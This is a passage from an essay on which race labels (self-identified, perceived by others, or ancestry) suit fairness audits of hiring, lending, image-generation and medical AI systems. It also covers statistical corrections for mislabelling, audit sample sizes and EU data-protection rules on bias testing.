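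Even a well-chosen name tests only how a model reacts to names. Törnberg's models called people with Black names hireable 3.1 points more often than people with White names, but called people who wrote in African American English hireable 30.5 points less often than those who wrote in standard English. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and stated race in 14.8 million requests for advice. When the same kind of cue indicated that users were Black or white, the answers to the two groups followed almost the same pattern across questions, with an average correlation of 0.98. When different kinds of cue indicated the same race, the correlation was only 0.66.

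A name test is too narrow to show that a model treats Black applicants fairly. Removing names wouldn't ensure fair treatment either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which nine models detected demographic identity from the remaining text of anonymised résumés.

### Perceived race at Airbnb

Airbnb chose to measure perceived race after guests complained that hosts had turned them away because of their race. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022) explain the choice in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*. Discrimination generally results from one person's perception of another, and Airbnb tells users that this is so "regardless of whether that perception is accurate". If a host refuses Tomás because he thinks Tomás is Mexican, the host has discriminated, however Tomás identifies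 himself.

For Airbnb, an outside partner assigns a race to each guest from a first name and a profile photograph. Airbnb groups its booking records so that no guest's record is unique, and the partner returns the labels in a form that Airbnb can't easily trace to an account. Airbnb also alters some labels before storing them. In simulations, these protections raised the minimum detectable change by up to 20%, which larger samples could offset.

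Fortune (2022) reported that the first published results covered 2021 and came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests. Guests the labellers saw as Black booked successfully 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for those they saw as white. According to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), the rates rose to 94.8% and 96.2% in 2023, which cut the gap from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. The rate for Latino or Hispanic guests rose from 93.4% to nearly 96%.

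Perceived race is the right kind of label for this question, but Airbnb's published categories are Asian, Black, Latino/Hispanic, white and other/unknown, so a labeller who sees Rima as Middle Eastern has no suitable category for her. If hosts refuse guests with Arab names, those refusals will be split between the white and other/unknown groups in the results.

The labels also use guests' photographs, which hosts may not see before they answer a request. Airbnb had already changed its site to show a guest's photograph only after a booking is confirmed. A Black guest named Emily is labeled Black because of her photograph, but the host who accepted or refused her request saw only her name. For that decision, a label based on the name would be closer to what the host perceived. The photograph may still matter indirectly, because hosts who have met a guest write reviews, and guests with reviews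 book more easily. Airbnb found that guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews.

### Unequal outcomes for a protected group

Software can disadvantage a racial group without reacting to anyone's name or face. Suppose a hiring tool ranks applicants higher if they live near an office in a mostly white suburb. A test that changes the names on the applications would find no difference, but the tool might still reject Black applicants far more often.

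US law can treat such a result as discrimination. Under a traditional guideline, federal employment regulators treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. Gao and colleagues note that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

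An audit of this kind compares the results of real applicants, and self-identified race is usually the best label. A man who identifies as Black but whom strangers take for white may have grown up in the same neighbourhood and gone to the same school as his darker-skinned brother. The hiring tool will treat them alike. If the auditor labels them from photographs, the first brother's rejection will count in the white group, as happened with the Hispanic customers in the invented bank. Morla and colleagues describe their own benchmark as a screening tool and no substitute for an audit of a company's real applicants.

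Self-identification works only if the form has a category for the protected group. A company that keeps records in the 1997 categories would have to ask about Arab ancestry separately.

Perceived race matters again when the claim is that someone intentionally treated individuals differently. A manager who rejects an Italian American he mistakes for an Arab has done the same thing as one who rejects Rima, but the Italian American would never appear in a self-identified Arab group. A single lawsuit can raise both kinds of claim, and an auditor would then need both self-identified and perceived race.

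### People in generated images

People in generated images have no self-identified race, so an auditor can record only their perceived race. Annotator labels are the right source because the suspected harm is that viewers will see a group in a demeaning or narrow range of roles. The labels can still fail if they use the wrong categories.

Suppose an auditor asks a generator for 100 pictures of terrorists, and most viewers would see 60 of the men as Middle Eastern, 25 as white and 15 as something else. If annotators have a Middle Eastern category, the stereotype is obvious. If they have to follow the old census definition, they will label 85 of the men white, and the audit will suggest that the generator stereotypes white people. A similar problem arises with pictures of gang members if annotators have no Latino category.

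Comparing the labels with census figures creates another problem. The census counts how people identify, and 57.8% of Americans are non-Hispanic white by that count. Hispanics are about 18.7% of the population. In the 2004 health survey, 98.4% of non-Hispanic white people and 26.8% of Hispanics said that others usually saw them as white. If those rates held nationally, the share of Americans who look white to others would be at least

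0.984 × 57.8% + 0.268 × 18.7% ≈ 61.9%

A generator that reproduced the appearance of the population perfectly would then seem to overrepresent white people by about four percentage points. This is a rough illustration because the survey measured reflected race. A better comparison would have the same annotators label a representative set of photographs of real Americans.

When a prompt names a group, high agreement between prompt and label can be a sign of stereotyping. If an auditor asks for "a Lebanese woman" and checks whether annotators see the result as Middle Eastern, a generator that always adds a headscarf and darker skin will do well. One that sometimes draws a light-skinned woman with uncovered hair will seem to make mistakes, though many Lebanese women look like that. The auditor should also record clothing, skin tone and setting, and check whether they vary as much as they do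 among real people.

Annotator labels also matter for tracing a stereotype to its source. Girrbach and colleagues used how often men and women appeared with particular words in the training data to predict 60 to 70% of the gender bias in two models: Stable Diffusion, which generates images, and CLIP, which links pictures to text. A similar calculation for race would depend on less certain labels.

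### Medical predictions

Choosing a label is hardest in medicine because a model can fail a group of patients for several unrelated reasons, and each requires a different label.

A program that looks for skin cancer in photographs may miss tumours on dark skin. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that nobody can check this without labels for skin characteristics. Self-identified race would be a weak substitute, since people who identify as Black or Hispanic have a wide range of skin tones.

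For an inherited disease, the relevant label is ancestry or, preferably, the result of a genetic test. Familial Mediterranean fever, for example, is much more common among Armenians, Turks, Arabs and some Jewish groups than among northern Europeans, but the 1997 definition counts nearly all of these people as white. A model could miss the disease in patients like Rima and still be very accurate for white patients as a whole.

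Perceived race fits better when a model has learned from doctors' decisions. If doctors gave less pain relief to patients they saw as Black, a model trained on their prescriptions may do the same to similar patients. The links between health and reflected race described earlier are another reason to collect perceived race. But hospitals rarely record how a doctor saw a patient, and a clerk's entry from years before may not match the doctor's impression.

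A model may also underestimate illness among people who have had less access to care, for instance because it uses past medical spending to estimate need. Exclusion from insurance or good hospitals affects whole families and neighbourhoods, including people a stranger would take for white, so self-identified race is usually the best available label for this kind of harm.

If the auditor doesn't know which mechanism is causing the harm, self-report is a sensible default. Observers' labels can seriously distort an audit. One based on the old veterans' records would have counted many of a model's errors for American Indians in the white group. Adding skin tone, ancestry or reflected race makes sense when there is a specific reason to suspect that it contributes to the harm.

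Chatbots that give medical advice usually respond to text and may never learn a user's race. Tonneau and colleagues had models answer questions such as whether a person with unexplained weight loss should see a doctor. The answers depended more on how a user's identity was conveyed than on which group the user belonged to. An auditor who labelled real users by self-identified race could measure whether one group got worse advice, but would need to vary the identity cues to find out why.

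### Who should decide?

Many researchers think there should be a general rule for which label to use. The strongest argument for self-identification is respect for people's autonomy. Race is part of how many people understand themselves, and they may reasonably object when a company or a paid annotator decides it for them. Gustafson and colleagues left race out of their image labels partly because misclassification can distress people.

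One reply is that an observer's label needn't contradict how a person identifies. "Three annotators thought this man looked white" describes the annotators' judgment, and Tomás can accept it and still identify as Hispanic. This reply works only if the label keeps the word "perceived", which is easily lost when others reuse the data. The argument from autonomy also assumes that people can give the answer they want. Most of the MENA people in Maghbouleh and colleagues' main sample chose white when the form had no MENA box, but few chose white alone when it had one. Self-report on the old form respected their autonomy only by letting them choose among the boxes it offered.

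Supporters of self-identification also appeal to legal practice. Federal statistical rules prefer self-report, and employers and mortgage lenders are supposed to ask people their race before guessing it. An audit that uses self-reported labels can be compared with official figures and other audits. These advantages matter for an audit of hiring or lending outcomes, but they count for less in a test of how others treat people, which the Supreme Court also considered in *Hernandez v. Texas*. Comparability also has limits, since the "white alone" population fell suddenly after the census form changed in 2020.

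The case for using perceived race is that people who discriminate act on what they see, hear or read, and seldom ask how a person identifies. UCLA notes that some scholars want federal surveys to ask about "street race", the race strangers would assume a person to be. Without such data, a study of police stops might treat Tomás and a dark-skinned Cuban American as equally exposed to discrimination on the street.

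Annotators may perceive race differently from the person who discriminates. A student in California, for example, may classify a face differently from a police officer in Texas. This is a good reason to choose annotators who resemble the decision-makers and to give them the same cues, but it doesn't make self-identification a better measure of what the officer saw.

An AI system may not sort people the way human observers do. A résumé screener could respond to a dialect or an address that no annotator would notice. Perceived race then describes how people would see the applicant, which may have little to do with the software's decision. An auditor who suspects this should test the cue directly, as Törnberg did with dialect, and use race labels to measure which groups the system's response to that cue harms.

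Some critics object to both kinds of label. Hanna and colleagues argue that fairness research too often treats race as a fixed attribute of a person, when it is a product of institutions and social relations. An audit that compares error rates for "Black" and "white" people can make the categories seem natural and distract from the policies that made them important. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial Categories in Machine Learning*, argue that designers who use racial categories help keep a hierarchy of unequal statuses in place, but that ignoring race hides racial inequality and may let it continue.

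This objection is clearly partly right, because the seven classes in FairFace are one team's choice, yet other researchers have reused them so often that they can look like facts about faces. But it doesn't justify giving up on measurement. Hanna and colleagues instead ask researchers to say which aspect of race they are measuring and why. Gustafson and colleagues went further by leaving race out of their dataset and warning users not to treat skin tone as a substitute for it. Researchers can therefore use the dataset to test whether software fails on darker skin, but not to test directly whether it treats people who look Middle Eastern differently from other people with the same skin tone.

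Benthall and Haynes propose a way around the dilemma. An algorithm would look for patterns of segregation in data, such as who lives near whom, and designers would then try to reduce disparities between the groups it found. This could work well for people at the edge of the category "white". In Dearborn, the algorithm might find a separate Arab American community even though official records list its members as white. It would be less useful for Rima if she lives among people of European descent in Ohio, because her address would not set her apart. The groups would also have no agreed names, so a court or regulator would still have to decide whether any of them was a legally protected group.

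## How audits can measure and correct the mismatch

After choosing the property to test, an auditor needs to find out how well the available labels match it. The most direct way is to collect both self-identified and observed race for at least some of the same people. This takes much less work than relabelling a whole dataset, and the comparison is sometimes enough to correct the disparity.

### Two labels for the same people

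The auditor first writes down whether the labels record self-identified or perceived race, and who belongs in each category. "White" needs a definition, such as "people who tick White and neither Hispanic nor Middle Eastern or North African (MENA)" or "people whom most annotators call white from a photograph, with Hispanic and Middle Eastern among the choices". *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, a checklist for medical models, treats consistent definitions as the minimum. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026), an audit of AI models that interpret images, meets this standard in two sentences. Its race labels come from annotators or from the prompts that generated the pictures, and the audit uses them only to compare perceived groups.

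The auditor then draws a random subsample, asks those people how they identify, and has annotators label them with the same categories. The audit should publish a table comparing the two sets of labels, along with the disparity under each. In the earlier example of an invented bank, the check that used only the application form had a disparity of 6.0 points by self-identification and 5.3 by annotator label. For the check that used only the photograph, the disparities were 4.3 and 6.0 points. A larger disparity under the annotators' labels suggests that a system reacts to appearance, although chance or other differential errors could also produce it.

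Reid, Obure and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data*, made this comparison for 727,079 births in Florida. They calculated the rate of life-threatening complications once with the race in the hospital's records and once with the race the mother had reported for the birth certificate. The statewide rates for white, Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander mothers hardly changed. For American Indian and Alaska Native mothers, the rate was 78.7% higher with the hospital's labels. Only a quarter of the women with that label had described themselves that way, so the hospital figure mostly describes other women. (One passage in the paper's discussion calls this rate underestimated, but the results show the opposite.)

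### A correction with numbers

Suppose the bank's auditor has annotator labels for all 10,000 customers and self-identified race for a random subsample. The form-only check wrongly rejected 4.383% of the customers labelled white and 9.688% of those labelled Hispanic. In the subsample, 93.62% of the people labelled white identify as white, and 94.81% of those labelled Hispanic identify as Hispanic. Each measured rate is a mixture of the two true rates, so the auditor can run the error formula backwards:

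true disparity = (9.688 − 4.383) / (0.9362 + 0.9481 − 1) = 5.305 / 0.8843 ≈ 6.0 points

true white rate = 4.383% − 0.0638 × 6.0 ≈ 4.0%

true Hispanic rate = 9.688% + 0.0519 × 6.0 ≈ 10.0%

With more groups, the auditor writes one such equation for each label and solves them together. The method becomes unreliable when the labels are close to random, because the divisor is then close to zero and a small error in it changes the answer a lot.

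A real subsample would only estimate the two shares. With 500 people, about 423 of them labelled white and 77 labelled Hispanic, sampling error could put the divisor anywhere from about 0.83 to 0.94, and the corrected disparity between 5.6 and 6.4 points. Random variation in which customers the check rejected adds more uncertainty than this, and the total margin of error for the corrected disparity is about 1.8 points either way.

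The auditor could instead ignore the annotators' labels and compare the self-identified groups within the 500. This needs no assumption about label errors, but the subsample has only about 100 Hispanic customers, so the margin of error would be about 6 points. The correction is worthwhile because it also uses the annotators' labels for the other 9,500 customers.

### When the correction makes things worse

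The correction needs a representative subsample. According to *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes*, a paper on measurement error in medical studies, error estimates can plausibly be carried over to a full study if the subsample is a random draw from that study. Borrowing the estimates from elsewhere is riskier. Florida's hospitals together recorded 80.8% of Hispanic mothers as Hispanic, but the rates for the middle half of individual hospitals ranged from 57.7% to 85.7%. Reid and colleagues therefore warn hospitals not to judge their own records by the state's figures.

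An audit needs a new divisor when the sizes of the groups change, even if the same annotators make mistakes at the same rates. In the earlier Hialeah example, the bank's audit measured a disparity of 1.7 points instead of 6. An auditor who used the divisor of 0.884 from the original sample would correct this to only 2 points.

The other condition, which is harder to check, is that the error is nondifferential, meaning that within each self-identified group, mislabeling is unrelated to the outcome being audited. The photograph check doesn't meet this condition. Its measured disparity of 6.0 points is already above the true figure of 4.3 for self-identified groups, and dividing by 0.884 raises it to 6.8.

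An auditor can look for this problem among people in the subsample who identify as Hispanic by comparing those labelled white with those labelled Hispanic. But a subsample of 500 would contain only about 27 people in the first group and 73 in the second. If the check rejected 4% of the first group and 10% of the second, that would be about one person and seven people, too few to tell the rates apart. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* increased its validation sample 100-fold to allow errors in recorded hepatitis C diagnoses to differ by race.

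Other corrections rely on different assumptions. Xin and colleagues describe BIRDiE, a correction for race inferred from surnames and addresses. It allows some differential error, but assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. That may be reasonable for insurance prices, but it is a bad assumption for a résumé screener that might react to names.

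### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

If no assumption seems safe, the auditor can report a range. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) consider any single figure spurious when outcomes and race are in separate datasets. A narrow range can still establish a disparity without untestable assumptions.

The range of possible disparities can be wide. At the bank, the form-only check wrongly rejected about 371 people labelled white and 149 labelled Hispanic. An auditor might know that 540 of the people labelled white identify as Hispanic and 80 of those labelled Hispanic identify as white, but not how many of the 540 or the 80 were wrongly rejected. The true disparity could then be anything from 2.2 points in favour of Hispanic customers to 26 points against them.

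A sensitivity analysis asks which of these possibilities are believable. Let x be the share of the 540 whom the check wrongly rejected, and y the share of the 80. Then

disparity in points = 2.8 + 33.75x − 5y

If x is between 5% and 15% and y is between 2% and 10%, the disparity is between 4.0 and 7.8 points. It would disappear only if the check rejected more than half of the 80 but less than 7% of the 540. Few people would find that plausible, so the auditor can say with some confidence that the check treats Hispanic customers worse, but can't say exactly how much worse. *Short Report*, on race misclassification in kidney transplant research, recommends sensitivity analyses for the same reason.

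A few true labels can narrow the range a great deal. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, tested this on models that predicted who had voted in six southern states. Each test used 150,000 voters, and the method got the true race of only 1,500. For everyone it had a probability b of being Black, calculated from name and address. The method estimates the disparity twice. One estimate counts each voter towards the Black group with weight b and towards the other group with weight 1 − b. The other is the slope of a regression line that predicts the outcome from b. In large samples,

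weighted estimate = true disparity − average Cov(outcome, race | b) / Var(race)

regression estimate = true disparity + average Cov(outcome, b | race) / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if Black voters tend to have higher outcomes than other voters with the same b. The second is positive if outcomes tend to rise with b among voters of the same race. The true disparity lies between the estimates when the two covariances have the same sign, which the auditor checks on the 1,500 known cases.

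The resulting ranges always contained the true disparity, allowing for sampling error. They were on average 3.8 times narrower than those from the method of Kallus and colleagues. That method's ranges ran from about −0.5 to 0.5, so they couldn't show which group was worse off. If the signs differ, the true disparity may lie outside the range. The method also needs a reasonable b, which for MENA people would have to come from a source other than the current census surname table.

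### Keeping every vote

Auditors can keep every annotator's vote instead of only the winning label. This takes almost no extra storage and records disagreement about people such as Rima, the Lebanese American in the earlier example whom half of strangers would call white. An auditor could then report error rates separately for faces that all, some or none of the annotators called white. If errors rise as fewer annotators call a face white, that is better evidence about perceived race than a comparison of two sharply divided groups.

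Collecting enough votes is the expensive part. With three votes per face, the estimated share of strangers who would call Rima white has a standard error of 29 percentage points. With 25 votes, the error falls to 10 points, but 10,000 faces then need 250,000 votes. A cheaper plan is to collect three votes for each face and add more only where those three disagree about whether it looks white. This plan will miss some ambiguous faces, since three strangers would agree about whether Rima looks white 25% of the time.

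The votes are more useful if the auditor also knows who cast them. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) argue in *CrowdWorkSheets* that annotators aren't interchangeable and that their disagreements can be informative. They cite a study of Twitter images from young people involved with gangs in Chicago, in which people with ties to the community gave significantly different labels from trained social work students. For race labels, recording annotators' backgrounds would show whether MENA annotators apply the label "white" differently from others. An auditor could also give more weight to annotators who resemble the landlords or recruiters the audit is about.

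This works only with a fair number of annotators from each background, and it requires collecting sensitive data about them. For its FHIBE photographs, Sony asked its vendors for annotators who varied in age, pronouns and ancestry, but accepted the vendors' best effort when that proved impractical. Hutiri and Hoag list a leak of annotators' personal details as one of the project's risks, and Sony keeps annotators' names separate from their demographic data.

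### Detailed categories and small groups

If a form records European, MENA and Hispanic origins separately, an auditor can combine the groups to approximate the 1997 census categories, the 2024 ones, or those in New York's hiring law. If it records only "white", the auditor can't separate those groups later. The merged groups are approximate because people's answers depend on the boxes they see. In the main MENA sample of Maghbouleh and colleagues' experiment, one in five people didn't choose white even when the form had no MENA box, so adding all MENA people to "white" would make that group slightly too large.

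People should also be able to choose more than one category. When the form had a MENA box, 27% of that sample ticked both MENA and white. A form that allowed only one choice would hide this, and records that hold only one race can force researchers to exclude people. Reid and colleagues left out 13,743 births to mothers who reported several races because the hospital records could not show more than one.

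Multiple answers complicate the analysis. If people who ticked both boxes count fully in both groups, they appear on both sides of the comparison and bring the two rates closer together. When Sony counted its annotators by ancestry, it split each person evenly across their sub-regions, so someone with six added a sixth to each. This keeps the total number of people correct but still puts the same people on both sides. Treating "both" as a separate group avoids the overlap but leaves three smaller groups instead of two.

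Small groups are the main cost of detail. Suppose a system's error rate is e0 for a very large comparison group and e1 for MENA people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an audit needs roughly

n = (1.96 × √(e0(1 − e0)) + 0.84 × √(e1(1 − e1)))² / (e1 − e0)²

An audit needs about 110 MENA people if the two rates are 4% and 10%, and about 850 if they are 4% and 6%. MENA people make up about 1% of the US population by the 2020 census count, so a random national sample would need about 11,000 people in the first case and 85,000 in the second. It makes more sense to recruit extra MENA participants and give each of them less weight when calculating figures for the whole population.

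Label errors further increase the sample size an audit needs. If nondifferential errors halve the measured disparity, the audit needs about four times as many people to detect it.

When the sample is too small, an audit should report its result as inconclusive. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), audits that ignore sampling error raise false alarms about small groups and overlook small but significant disparities in large ones. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's audit of software that reviews requests for medical treatment, handles this fairly well. It tolerated disparities of up to 5 points in either direction and reported that the evidence for racial groups was weaker because some had few members. Auditors can also merge small groups to get a usable figure, as long as they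 keep the detailed labels for a larger audit later.

### People who can't be asked, or won't answer

Dual labelling works only if auditors can reach the people in the data. They cannot ask the millions of people in scraped web photographs how they identify, and most of those people never agreed to take part. Auditors who use such images can test for bias by perceived race, and should state that this is what they measured.

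Public records sometimes offer a way round this. *UFPR-PEs* (2026) is a Brazilian face recognition benchmark that pairs images of politicians with the race or colour they declared in official records. The paper warns that electoral quotas and public funding rules may influence what candidates declare. Politicians are also a poor sample of the public. An auditor could instead recruit consenting volunteers, compare their answers with annotators' labels, and apply the resulting error rates to the scraped images, but error rates measured on one set of people often transfer badly to another.

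Some of the people an auditor asks will refuse to answer. Suppose the auditor asks 500 customers labelled white, 400 answer, and 24 of those identify as Hispanic. That is 6% of the answers, but the share among all 500 could be anywhere from 4.8% to 24.8%, depending on the 100 who didn't reply. The audit should publish the refusal rate for each observed group, since a much higher rate in one group suggests that the subsample isn't representative. FHIBE's participants could decline some questions about themselves and can still withdraw their data. They should have those choices, but withdrawals may prevent a later auditor from repeating an earlier test exactly.

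The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle bans organisations from processing data on racial or ethnic origin. Explicit consent is an exception, but van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, points out that in many situations an organisation can't obtain valid consent. A job applicant, for example, may not feel free to refuse. He also describes an audit of the Dutch student finance agency's fraud detection system. The auditors had no ethnicity data and instead tested for bias against groups without legal protection.

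The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a further exception for bias testing in Article 10(5), but only for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, the companies that develop them or have them developed. That article no longer exists. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. Providers of high-risk systems may now process data on race and other sensitive characteristics where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under six conditions:

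- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is sooner.
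- The provider records why it needed the data.

Article 4a also extends the permission, under the same conditions, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. It doesn't require them to test for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to test for it from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

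The "strictly necessary" standard was disputed during the negotiations. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators in January 2026 to keep it, and according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the final deal reinstated it.

The new article gives European auditors a much clearer legal basis for dual labelling, and the necessity test is probably easier to meet for a subsample than for a whole customer file. Two of the conditions create difficulties, though. Because the data must be deleted, next year's audit has to ask people again. The ban on access by other parties, read literally, could also shut out an independent auditor, who would then have to rely on the company's own count. Publishing the table comparing the two labels should still be possible, provided no cell is small enough to identify anyone, which is most likely to be a problem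 for the smallest groups.
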